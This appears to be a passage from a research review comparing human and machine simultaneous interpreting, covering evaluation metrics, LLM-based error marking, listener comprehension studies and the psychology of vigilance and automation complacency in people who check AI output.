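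Results elsewhere would probably be somewhat weaker, for two reasons. Yan and colleagues had no separate recordings for testing the finished method, so its rules may suit these recordings particularly well. The interpreters who scored the outputs also used criteria close to those in EviSI, including accepting condensed translations that stay faithful, so some agreement between their scores and EviSI's would be expected from that alone.

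Yan and colleagues then applied EviSI to four other systems in five language directions, without human ratings. Its rankings broadly matched COMET's, but this is weak support for EviSI, since they built it because COMET can score the worse version higher. In one of their examples, the interpreters preferred a system that condensed a repeated warning without losing the message, while COMET gave a higher score to a wordier system. From English to Japanese, EviSI and COMET ranked different systems first, and only human raters could determine which ranking was right.

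### Asking ChatGPT to mark errors

An organiser cannot tell from a score which sentences were wrong, so Korybski and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, could produce a list of errors similar to their human evaluators'. They focused on omissions in English-to-Polish interpretations of short talks.

In early tests, the researchers pasted one speech and its interpretation into ChatGPT with detailed instructions. ChatGPT's F1 score was between 0.72 and 0.90, close to the agreement between the two evaluators, but some judgements still differed. For example, when an interpreter left out "when this happens", the human evaluator rated the omission as major because it broke the link to the previous sentence, while ChatGPT rated it as minor.

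When the researchers uploaded a file with 40 pairs of texts, ChatGPT put comments in random places and deleted whole pages. When they then gave the full instructions once and asked it to repeat the procedure for each new pair, its lists became shorter and less accurate. In extreme cases it found less than 10% of the omissions that people had marked. It once accepted an interpretation that replaced type 2 diabetes with a vague "risk group", and said that the health risk was correctly stated.

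When given the whole set one pair at a time, ChatGPT found between 0% and 85% of the omissions, depending on the text. It averaged 40%, 35% and 48% for the three speeches, so it typically missed more than half. These figures exclude any real errors that only ChatGPT found, so they slightly understate its usefulness as a second reader.

The researchers also built a customised version of ChatGPT with rules and sample evaluations. It found 60% of the errors in its first text, but between 2% and 28% in later tests on six texts. It skipped lines, shortened source sentences and invented new ones, such as one about the benefits of volunteering that no speaker had said. Each correction to its instructions caused a new problem elsewhere.

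These tests took place in 2025, and GPT-4o is several generations behind the models available in December 2026. Korybski and colleagues advise later researchers to use current models. The closest test of a newer model is EviSI, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges the errors. EviSI also avoids some of the failures in the Polish study by giving the model one narrow task at a time and using ordinary software to check the structure of its reports. But Yan and colleagues compared only EviSI's scores with human scores, not the individual errors it marked with those marked by people, so their results don't show what share of errors it finds.

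Researchers could measure how well people and programs find errors by planting known errors in transcripts and giving the same texts to a current model and to trained evaluators. They could then count how many planted errors each one missed and how many false errors it reported, without assuming that the evaluators had found every error.

Older studies asked language models for an overall rating instead. Wang and Fantinuoli found GPT-3.5 closest to human ratings among the four methods they tried, but their evaluators agreed too little to provide a stable standard for comparison. In Wang and Wang's study, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest correlation of any single metric, at 0.66, but its scores also varied the most from one minute of a recording to the next.

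### Scores without a setting

Downie and Moorkens have a more basic objection to all these metrics, which measure how closely a translation matches a source or a reference, not whether it served the people in the room. They argue that quality depends above all on whether interpreting achieved its purpose in a particular situation, so an evaluation that leaves out the situation does not measure quality at all.

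Downie and Moorkens point out that researchers can class the same behaviour as good or bad depending on the setting. In one study of church services, the interpreters regularly added linking words, which the researcher thought helped the congregation. Another study of church interpreting counted similar additions as errors. Downie and Moorkens also describe a philosophy conference where every listener put fidelity to the speaker's meaning first, but no two of them agreed on what that meant. Anyone designing a metric has to choose one answer to such questions and apply it to every event.

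Metrics tend to match human scores better when the human raters follow detailed rules. Downie and Moorkens think this happens because the rules make people judge more like machines, leaving out the social side of the event. This may be partly true of EviSI's results. But the evidence from Gile and from the Polish evaluators suggests that clear rules also improve the match by removing disagreement that has nothing to do with the setting. Two trained evaluators can agree that a "not" is missing and still consider the audience.

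The arguments for metrics are that they take less work than human scoring and give more consistent results. A team that changes its system every week cannot ask interpreters to score thousands of outputs each time, and a person may score the same output differently a month later. Korybski and colleagues add that companies release new versions so quickly that slow evaluations struggle to keep up. Downie and Moorkens accept that metrics can compare automatic systems with each other and give a first impression of quality, as long as researchers do not present the scores alone as a measure of quality. They also warn that easily obtained scores can distort development, citing a 2021 paper that calls for researchers to stop using BLEU, partly because developers had built systems to score well on it.

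How much a metric's bias matters depends on the comparison. When a developer tests two versions of one system on the same recordings, a bias against condensed translations lowers both scores by a similar amount, unless the change was meant to make the system condense more. In a comparison between an interpreter and a machine, the bias mainly lowers the interpreter's score, because the interpreter condenses more. BLEU and COMET are therefore reasonable tools for comparing versions of a system, but they are poor for comparing interpreters with machines, where trained people should mark at least a sample of the output.

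EviSI's list of evidence could partly address the objection. A language model now decides how important each fact is, but an organiser could do this instead, before anyone scores a translation. For a briefing on drug safety, the organiser would give every dose a 3 and the thanks to the hosts a 1. At a retirement party, the thanks might matter most. The score would then reflect the event's purpose, though it would still be based on a text and would leave out delay and tone of voice.

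## What listeners notice and understand

Scoring schemes are based on the assumption that a translation with fewer or milder errors leaves listeners better informed. To test this, researchers have to play translations to people who need them and check what those listeners understood.

### Journalists at a climate press conference

Matsushita (2026), in *Understanding AI interpreting in context*, ran such a test with 56 current and former journalists in Japan. They watched the opening speech of an online press conference that Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, gave to the Japan National Press Club in December 2024. He spoke for just under 12 minutes at an easy pace of about 112 words a minute. Half the journalists heard the professional who had interpreted the event live, one of the leading interpreters in Japan. The other half heard KUDO AI Speech Translator, a commercial system, using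 the engine available in February 2025. Matsushita chose a female synthetic voice to match the interpreter's.

A research firm balanced the two groups by age, gender and years in journalism. Everyone watched the video once and could take notes. They then answered ten questions: five with a single correct answer, three that asked them to select every correct statement, and two to answer in their own words. They could also choose "I don't know".

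People who listened to the interpreter answered an average of 4.50 out of ten questions correctly, compared with 3.71 for those who listened to the machine. The totals by question type show where the gap came from.

| Correct answers | Interpreter's 28 listeners | Machine's 28 listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Five single-choice questions | 72 of 140 | 72 of 140 |
| Three "select all" questions | 22 of 84 | 13 of 84 |
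| Two open questions | 32 of 56 | 19 of 56 |
| All ten questions | 126 of 280 | 104 of 280 |

The interpreter's listeners and the machine's listeners scored the same on questions about single facts. The interpreter's listeners did better only on questions that required a complete list or an explanation. When asked what Japanese business leaders had told Stiell, 11 of the interpreter's listeners gave an adequate answer, compared with four of the machine's. Those four mostly wrote isolated keywords such as "clean energy" and left out the argument that connected them.

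Although the two groups of listeners tied on single facts overall, they differed widely on some questions, in both directions. When asked what the G7 countries had promised, 19 of the interpreter's listeners and eight of the machine's chose the correct answer. On the effect of climate policy on Japan's economy, the machine's listeners led 18 to seven. The correct answer was "Growth of the clean energy industry". Stiell had spoken four times of a "clean energy boom", and KUDO translated the phrase literally each time, which made the answer easier to recognise. The interpreter used more refined expressions, probably because the borrowed word "boom" sounds too informal in Japanese diplomacy.

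An error score would not count the interpreter's choice as a mistake, but her listeners seem to have answered fewer questions correctly because of it. The choice may have made the point harder to grasp, or the test may have favoured familiar wording. Questions based on the original speech tend to favour a translation that stays close to it, so the test may understate the interpreter's lead.

### How much the gap proves

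Matsushita says the interpreter's group did better on eight of the ten questions, but her table shows seven, with a tie on the question about Japan's strengths. She gives no standard deviations or significance tests. Following Karin Reithofer, whose comprehension experiments she adapted, she argues that such tests are inadequate for judging whether two versions have an equivalent effect on listeners.

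The gap may have come from chance differences between the groups. With 28 people in each, a gap of 0.79 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if individual scores had a standard deviation below about 1.5 points. The standard deviation would be about 1.3 if each person's ten answers were unrelated. It is probably higher, because people who do well on one question tend to do well on others, so the gap may or may not be significant. The result also comes from only one speech and one exceptionally good interpreter.

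Matsushita mainly blames the machine's delivery. Participants called it "flat" and "mechanical", and she argues that without emphasis and natural pauses they had to work harder to follow each sentence, which left less attention for the argument. This would explain why they remembered facts but not how they were connected. However, she relied on participants' comments and did not measure pitch or pauses. The two versions also differed in wording and timing, and she herself suggests that the machine's version lacked the connecting words needed to follow the business leaders' case. An experimenter could separate the effects of voice and wording by having an interpreter read the machine's text aloud and a synthetic voice read the interpreter's.

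*The Loop We Didn't Choose* (Vlachopoulos, 2026), an editorial in the same journal issue, compares this result with Ioannidis's study, in which the interpreter made more errors than the machine. Vlachopoulos concludes that people understand more from human interpreters, "even with less information". If so, a simple error count would rank the interpreter and the machine in the wrong order. But the two studies cannot establish how errors relate to understanding, because Ioannidis did not test his Greek versions on listeners and Matsushita did not count the errors in her two Japanese versions.

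Liang and Lu (2025), in *The evaluation and reception of the translation quality of three translation modalities*, compared viewers' opinions with an error-based score, though for live subtitles rather than a voice. The 80 viewers were translation students in China, who judged software-assisted interpreting, machine translation with live human corrections, and uncorrected machine translation. They preferred the corrected machine translation, mostly for its accuracy, efficiency and clarity, but a version of the NTR model that also scored emotional energy rated the interpreting slightly higher. The students had taken turns as interpreters, editors and hosts, so they were not typical viewers.

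### What users say they want

Opinion surveys suggest that users care most about accuracy. In 1986, Hildegund Bühler asked members of AIIC to rate how important various features of interpreting were. Ingrid Kurz later put eight of the same criteria to delegates at a medical conference, a conference on quality control and a Council of Europe meeting. *Conference Interpreting* (Kurz 2001) compares the average ratings on a four-point scale.

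| Criterion | 47 interpreters (Bühler) | 124 delegates (Kurz) |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense as the original | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Logical cohesion | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Correct terminology | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Fluency | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Correct grammar | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Pleasant voice | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Native accent | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Both groups put sense first and accent last. Kurz also describes a larger survey by Peter Moser, for which AIIC members interviewed 201 people at 84 meetings. When asked what they expected, people most often mentioned faithfulness to the original without being prompted. Most preferred an interpreter who concentrated on essentials to one who gave a complete version, although those under 30 cared more about completeness. The general preference for essentials supports interpreters who condense, and suggests that a machine's fuller coverage may not be an advantage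 with every audience.

What users say they want from interpreters depends on how researchers ask. Downie and Moorkens describe a 2011 study by Eraslan in which users, when asked about interpreting in general, described the interpreter as an uninvolved channel for the speaker's words. When she asked about the event they were attending, they wanted interpreters to explain cultural terms and clear up misunderstandings. Surveys also measure what people think they value, which may differ from what affects their judgement when they listen.

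### A lively voice and a monotonous one

Ángela Collados Aís, a researcher at the University of Granada, tested this difference in 1998. She prepared interpretations with lively or monotonous intonation and deliberately added mistakes to some of them. According to Kurz, listeners generally rated the lively versions with mistakes above the monotonous versions that kept the full sense of the original. Yet users had ranked intonation near the bottom of their list and keeping the full sense at the top.

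Studies have not consistently found an effect of monotony. Collados Aís (2016) reports in *Quality Assessment and Intonation in Simultaneous Interpreting* that her own 2007 repeat failed to confirm it, although Garzone had found it in 2003 and Holub (2010) found it again in *Does Intonation Matter?*. The type of listener also seems to matter, since people in the natural sciences were less sensitive to intonation than those in the humanities. Gile saw something similar at a medical conference in 1990, where delegates rated the interpreters' delivery below other qualities but did not mark down the interpretation as a whole.

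In a 2008 follow-up, Collados Aís used two versions of an interpretation that differed only in intonation, one lively and one monotonous. Ten language lecturers and eight final-year interpreting students rated both on a five-point scale. One group heard the lively version first, and the other heard it second. The table shows how much higher the lively version was rated.

| Rating | Lively version first | Monotonous version first |
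|---|---|---|
| Intonation | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Overall quality | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Interpreter's professionalism | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Interpreter's reliability | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Cohesion | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The words were the same and the listeners hardly changed their ratings of accuracy, but they trusted the lively interpreter more. They all taught or studied at a translation faculty, so they may have been better than most audiences at separating the voice from the content. In the 1998 study, monotony also lowered ratings of the content. De Gregoris (2015) reviewed this research and also concluded that voice, fluency and rhythm affect how listeners judge accuracy and fidelity to the original.

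A monotonous voice may make people remember less, but this is less certain. In *Efectos de la entonación monótona sobre la recuperación de la información* (2001), Collados Aís reported an experiment with 42 university lecturers and 15 professional interpreters, and concluded that monotony harmed recall. Her later summary, in *La entonación monótona y la calidad de la interpretación simultánea* (2016), is more cautious. Specialist listeners tended to remember more from the lively version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

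Human interpreters can also be hard to listen to. They pause in unusual places and stress words that ordinary speakers would not. In a 1994 study by Miriam Shlesinger, listeners remembered less from interpreting than from a text read aloud. Users in Collados Aís's discussion groups expected interpreters to sound somewhat monotonous, so a flat synthetic voice may bother an audience less than a comparison with ordinary speech would suggest.

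### Why listeners judge by delivery

People can believe that sense matters most and still rate a lively voice highly, because most listeners cannot compare the translation with the original and so judge what they can hear. A hesitant voice is a reasonable clue that a human interpreter is struggling. It is a much weaker clue with software, which can produce a wrong sentence as smoothly as a correct one.

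Kurz summarises Gile's argument that delegates listen closely only to the parts that concern them and judge the rest by its presentation. They may then praise a session that the interpreters thought had gone badly. Listeners can also be too harsh, and some users in the surveys blamed the interpreter when the speaker had been unclear.

Some listeners understand the original speech well enough to notice a changed figure or a missing "not". Kurz cites Finnish delegates who often understood the English speaker and used the interpretation as support, much like subtitles. Opinions from a mixed audience are therefore more useful if the organiser also asks how well each person understood the original language.

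### Rating while listening, and questions afterwards

In continuous rating, listeners press buttons during a speech to show how satisfied they are with the translation, instead of giving a general opinion at the end. *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, a 2022 experiment on flickering captions, combined this method with factual questions and found the ratings reliable when the judges knew at least some of the source language.

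Continuous rating shows when a translation becomes hard to follow. If ratings drop in the eighth minute, a developer can check whether the system had fallen behind, garbled a sentence or begun to flicker. But people react slightly after a fault, so matching a button press to a particular phrase takes some guesswork, and pressing buttons distracts them from the speech. Most importantly, listeners can only react to problems they notice. They will miss a sentence that was omitted without an obvious gap, and may even give a good rating to a fluent sentence with a false meaning. The method also requires judges who know some of the source language, which excludes the people who depend on the translation most.

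Comprehension questions can show that a listener missed or misunderstood a point, even if the listener was happy with the translation. But they cover only the passages the researcher asks about, and correct answers may come from guessing or prior knowledge. In Matsushita's study, seven of the interpreter's 28 listeners answered the question about the economy correctly, the number expected from random choice among four options. Nineteen of the 56 journalists had reported on climate before, and no group answered the questions without hearing the speech, so it is impossible to tell how much the journalists already knew.

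How answers are scored also matters. Stiell gave four reasons to promote clean energy, and journalists had to select all four to earn the point, so someone who remembered three scored the same as someone who remembered none. A mark for each correct reason would have shown whether a listener had missed one reason or all of them.

### Errors that sound right

Comprehension tests could detect fluent distortions, but only if researchers design them to. On Matsushita's five single-choice questions, the interpreter's listeners chose 54 wrong answers. The machine's listeners chose 47 and answered "I don't know" more often. These results give no sign that the machine left people with more false beliefs. But the questions tested the speech's main points, and none targeted a particular mistake in either translation.

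A better test would begin with someone who knows both languages comparing the translation with the original. The researcher would then include each plausible mistake among the possible answers. For the health official's speech, in which "fell by" became "fell to", the question would ask for the new maternal mortality rate and offer both 60 and 140 deaths per 100,000 births as options. Asking people how sure they are would help to distinguish guesses from false beliefs. The test should also include the interpreter's distortions, because they can sound just as fluent. For example, Fantinuoli and Prandi's raters gave the mistaken "underestimating" high marks for clarity.

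Satisfaction surveys cannot detect errors that users don't notice, because a user who never learns that a figure was wrong has no reason to lower the score. Kurz defines quality as the service users receive minus the service they expected. By this formula, satisfaction can also rise simply because people expect little, as they may from a free translation app. Kurz argues that interpreters who depend on satisfied clients need to know what those clients want, which is sensible business advice, but she accepts that users' perceptions cannot be the only measure of quality.

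More natural synthetic voices could make the problem worse. In Collados Aís's follow-up, livelier intonation raised the interpreter's perceived reliability by at least one point out of five, although the words were the same. If synthetic voices have the same effect, developers could make their systems sound more trustworthy without correcting any errors, and listeners would be even less likely to doubt a critical one. Usually, only someone who can follow both the speaker and the translation can catch such an error as it happens.

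## How attention declines during long tasks

A person who checks a live translation may have to do it for a whole morning, so it matters how long people can keep this up. Interpreting researchers have studied how accuracy falls when an interpreter works for too long. Psychologists have studied people who do little except watch for rare events, and have counted how many they miss as time passes. Results from one task may not apply to the other, because interpreters have too much to do, while people on watch miss things even though they have very little to do.

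### Interpreting for too long

The evidence for half-hour turns in interpreting comes largely from a pilot study in Geneva. Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac (1998), in *Prolonged turns in interpreting*, measured interpreters' quality and stress as their turns grew longer. They concluded that interpreters who work for more than about 30 minutes risk a decline in quality, probably from a combination of psychological and physiological causes. Moser-Mercer (2005), in *Remote interpreting*, adds that errors of meaning accounted for most of the drop, while grammar, style and intonation hardly suffered. Listeners who judge an interpreter by delivery would therefore have little reason to suspect a decline.

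Korpal (2016), in *Interpreting as a stressful activity*, reports that the Geneva team also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, and concluded that long turns may raise stress as well as lower quality. But only five interpreters took part, and Korpal warns against generalising from so few. Five people are enough to suggest that accuracy falls, but not to establish whether a typical interpreter's limit is 20, 30 or 40 minutes. Later writers have often been less careful. For example, *Video Relay Service Interpreters’ Experiences with Caller Behavior* (2025) treats as established that performance declines after 20 to 30 minutes.

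Tired interpreters may not notice that they are getting worse. *When Perception is not a Reality*, from NAJIT, the American association of court interpreters, warns that they may carry on for another 30 minutes before they realise. The article names no study, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. The claim is still plausible, because an interpreter who has misunderstood a sentence has no reason to doubt the translation. Gerver's experiments on speed also suggested that overloaded interpreters leave more of their own mistakes uncorrected.

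A better-controlled study followed in April 1999, at a three-day meeting of the International Telecommunication Union. Six interpreters in the French team alternated between a booth in the conference room and one at the University of Geneva, where they followed the meeting on a 15-inch screen. This allowed Moser-Mercer to compare each interpreter's work in the two places. Two experienced interpreters independently marked samples from the beginning, middle and end of turns, giving errors of meaning the most weight.

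Five of the six interpreters made fewer errors in the conference room than in the remote booth. Quality stayed roughly level throughout a 30-minute turn in the conference room, but errors began to rise after 15 to 18 minutes in the remote booth. That timing is probably imprecise, because the samples were about 12 minutes apart. The overall difference between the two booths was only just statistically significant. The result supports the view that interpreters can manage half-hour turns under good conditions. Moser-Mercer relies on the 1998 pilot for what happens after 30 minutes.

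The 1999 study also shows that the limit depends on working conditions. Moser-Mercer suggests that experienced interpreters save effort by doing much of the work automatically, and that an unfamiliar setting makes them do some of it consciously again. The interpreters in the study also could not look around the room for clues to what was happening. Remote interpreting has changed a lot since 1999, so the 15-minute figure may not apply to today's platforms, although Chmiel et al. still cite this early research on fatigue.

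Stress measurements have been a poor guide to when an interpreter should stop. The six interpreters reported somewhat more anxiety in the remote booth, but the difference was not significant and their cortisol levels hardly changed. In Korpal's own pilot, ten trainees had higher heart rates when interpreting faster speech, but their blood pressure did not differ significantly. He also describes a large study for AIIC in which interpreters were more stressed at the microphone than when helping a colleague. But research on watching shows that lower stress does not mean better attention.

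Newer studies have looked for signs of tiredness that do not depend on marking errors. In *Working memory exertion after simultaneous interpreting in bilinguals*, Chou, Birba and colleagues (2026) gave 50 trainees a memory test with shapes and colours. About half then interpreted for ten minutes while the others did a reading comprehension task, and everyone repeated the test. The readers improved, as people usually do with practice, but the interpreters did not. Ten minutes of interpreting seems to use up some mental capacity that the memory test also needs. However, the interpreters only failed to improve rather than getting worse, and they were students working into their second language, which is usually harder.

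In *Fundamental frequency as an acoustic mirror of interpreters' cognitive states*, Shao and Defrancq (2025) found that interpreters' voices tended to rise in pitch as they worked, and linked this to fatigue. But they assumed that fatigue grows with time and did not measure it separately, so the rise could have another cause.

Nobody yet knows how months or years of this load affect interpreters. Kilian Seeber, an interpreting researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that there was no real long-term study, according to openparliament.ca. In his own experiment, people interpreted for only 40 minutes in total, with a 15-minute break after every ten minutes.

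### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

Participants sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small jump every second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which was easy to see for anyone paying attention. There were 12 double jumps in each half hour, 45 seconds to ten minutes apart.

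| Half hour | Double jumps detected |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 74% |
| Third | 73% |
| Fourth | 72% |

On average, people missed about two of the 12 signals in the first half hour and about three in each of the others. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*, and nearly all of it happened between the first and second half hours. In a 1974 review of similar experiments, Warren Teichner found that at least half of the eventual loss usually occurred within the first 15 minutes. A half-hour turn suits interpreters because their accuracy holds up for about that long, but a person watching for signals may already have lost much of their initial accuracy by then.

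Mackworth also found ways to prevent the decline. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept their original hit rate. So did people who were told after each signal whether they had caught or missed it. When he telephoned participants in the middle of the watch and asked them to do even better, their detection recovered for a while.

### Missing signals and reporting fewer

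The *hit rate* is the share of real signals that a person reports. It cannot show by itself how well someone is paying attention, because a person who pressed the key every second would score 100%. Researchers therefore also record the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless events that the person wrongly reports.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, uses these two rates to separate two abilities that are easy to confuse. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell signals from harmless events. The *response criterion* is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. A cautious person with a strict criterion makes few false alarms but misses more signals. The usual formulas are

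sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Higher sensitivity means that people are better at telling signals from non-signals, and a higher criterion means that they are more reluctant to report a signal.

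The table describes a hypothetical factory inspector who checks 1,100 bottles in half an hour, 100 of them cracked. The first row shows the inspector's performance at the start of the shift, and the other rows show two ways the hit rate could fall from 84% to 70%.

| | Cracked bottles caught, of 100 | Sound bottles rejected, of 1,000 | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 84 | 50 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
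| Later, stricter criterion | 70 | 17 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Later, lower sensitivity | 70 | 120 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The inspector misses 30 cracked bottles in both later cases. In the second row, the inspector sees the cracks as well as before but reports only the clearest ones, so 80% of the rejected bottles are cracked. In the third row, the inspector has become worse at telling cracked bottles from sound ones, and only 37% of the rejected bottles are cracked.

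The two problems need different remedies. Telling inspectors to report anything doubtful, or giving them feedback more often, could correct a strict criterion but would not help an inspector who has stopped seeing the cracks. That inspector may need a rest or a second person. A test of how well someone checks a system must therefore count false alarms as well as misses. Mackworth's hit rates alone cannot show which change took place.

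### Conditions that make the decline worse

Attention declines more steeply when signals are faint or events arrive quickly. The decline also depends on whether the task requires memory. In some tasks, everything needed for the decision is visible at once, as when a person checks whether two lines on a screen are the same length. In others, the person must compare each new line with a standard length held in memory.

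Raja Parasuraman's *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979) found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell over time only when the task relied on memory and events came quickly. In other conditions, people reported fewer signals mainly because they needed stronger evidence before reporting one. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies by Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell in some other conditions. The size of the drop depended partly on whether people were judging a physical feature, such as length, or symbols, such as digits.

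Checking speech by ear falls on the difficult side of this division because it relies on memory. Gile adds that even people who revise written translations struggle to sustain attention and often miss errors when it wavers.

People miss rare signals more often than common ones, even before they have spent long on a task. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in artificial images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced most of this effect to a stricter criterion for reporting a target. People who rarely find anything come to expect nothing, so they say "no" more readily.

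The fewer errors a machine makes, the larger the share of them a human checker is likely to miss, though the total number that get through can still fall. For example, a checker who misses 7% of 100 errors lets seven through, while one who misses 30% of ten errors lets three through. But the second checker catches only seven errors, compared with 93 for the first, in the same hours of work.

### Exhaustion or boredom

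Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. According to the exhaustion account, watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can replace it. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). People rate dull watching tasks as demanding and report more distress afterwards, and blood flow to the brain declines along with performance. Detection also falls more when the task is harder, as one would expect if effort were the cause.

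According to the boredom account, attention declines because people are bored, not because they have used up a mental resource. Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues argued in the late 1990s that monotony lets people slip into responding without thinking, and others have blamed mind-wandering. Mackworth's telephone call fits this account well, because asking people to try harder could not restore a used-up resource. The account is less able to explain the results from harder tasks, which ought to hold people's attention better than easy ones.

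Rest would help whether attention declines from exhaustion or boredom, so the benefit of alternating half hours does not show which is responsible. Both causes probably operate, in proportions that depend on the task. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) models a worker who repeats the same operation with a chance of success that changes over time, and who must start again after each failure. The paper starts from the exhaustion account, but boredom would also lower the worker's chance of success, so the same model would fit a decline from either cause.

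Researchers also disagree about whether sensitivity falls at all. In a 2016 article in *Psychological Review*, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek pointed out that false alarms are so rare in many vigilance experiments that a drop in them cannot be seen. Suppose the factory inspector wrongly rejects one sound bottle in 1,000 at first and later only one in 10,000. A test with 200 sound bottles will usually show no false alarms in either period. The hit rate falls while the false-alarm rate seems to stay at zero, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though only the criterion changed.

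This objection weakens many older results but not all of them, since some experiments produced enough false alarms to measure. A test needs to be long or difficult enough for people to make some false alarms. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether a checker has become cautious or has stopped listening.

### When the decline does not appear

Peter Hancock argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that laboratory conditions partly cause the decline in attention. Experimenters give people a pointless task they did not choose and cannot vary, then find that their attention drifts. People at work may have better reasons to concentrate and more freedom to decide how they do it.

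A trial of nearly 1.2 million women in English breast screening supports him to some extent. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches and in the same order, so if both tired towards the end, they would be more likely to miss cancers in the same women. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through some batches in reverse order, which should have caught more cancers if attention was fading. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women in the reversed group and 0.87% of the others, which is no real difference.

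The signals in this trial were rare and hard to see, so the decline should have been steep, judging by the laboratory results. Reversing the order probably made no difference partly because the readers set their own pace. They could pause, look again or take a break, whereas Mackworth's pointer kept moving. Speech also keeps moving, so checking a live translation is more like watching Mackworth's clock than reading mammograms. The readers were also trained professionals who knew what a miss could mean for a patient.

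### Watching a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants only had to watch, but people who supervise machines often have other work to do and know that the machine is usually right. The tendency to check such a machine less closely is called *automation complacency*.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported two experiments with 40 people in all, using a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the first, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the fuel supply while an automatic program monitored a set of engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any fault the program missed, over four 30-minute sessions.

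For some participants, the program caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56%. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People whose program varied caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for people whose program was constant. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. People with a constant program seem to have learned that they could leave the gauges alone, while the others kept checking them.

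In the second experiment, participants had no joystick or fuel to manage and only watched the gauges. They caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that the people in the first experiment could still detect faults but were looking elsewhere, because they had two other tasks to do and the program seemed to be monitoring the gauges well.

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the term "vigilance decrement" for doctors becoming less vigilant because an AI tool rarely errs. In the laboratory, the vigilance decrement occurs in people whose only task is to watch, whereas automation complacency occurs mainly in people with competing work, though the two may well occur together. In a simulated 40-minute drive by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton (2018), drivers who only had to supervise an automated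 car detected fewer hazards as time went on.

Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". Someone doing three tasks at once has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to check the most reliable one least often. Even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove carelessness. To show complacency, a researcher would first have to work out how often the person should have looked. Moray's point is a good reason not to blame the operator, but a missed failure is just as dangerous to passengers when the pilot's neglect of the gauges was reasonable.

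In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Seeing automation fail helps somewhat more. In a 2008 study, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained people to use a program that diagnosed faults in an industrial process. Some trainees saw the program make mistakes, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything.

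### People who check AI output

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 AI systems in use relied mainly on people to evaluate their output. It also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. These figures help managers decide how much work to send to reviewers, but they don't measure whether reviewers are as careful in the third hour as in the first.

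*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some idea of how checking slackens, based on accounts from people who supervised AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). They checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. Much of this was deliberate, and one participant said that high-value work never went out without changes. But others described staying busy with the agent while checking only superficially, such as whether it had finished or the result looked plausible. Some only realised afterwards that they had stopped checking properly.

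These accounts fit the complacency experiments better than Mackworth's. The participants had other work and chose where to direct their attention. However, people cannot report errors they never noticed, so interviews cannot show how many they missed or how quickly that number grew.

Wrong output from AI can also mislead a checker from the first minute, before tiredness sets in. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. This is *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's answer in place of one's own judgement. Studies that compare people working with and without AI can detect this effect, but cannot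 separate it from tiredness unless they also report accuracy by time.

Such experiments would need a few changes to measure the effect of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them, and also tracking whether users disagree with the agent less often over time. Planted errors are the better measure, since users may disagree less simply because the agent has improved. The errors would have to be spread evenly over the session, or ordered differently for each person, so that the harder ones did not happen to fall at the end.

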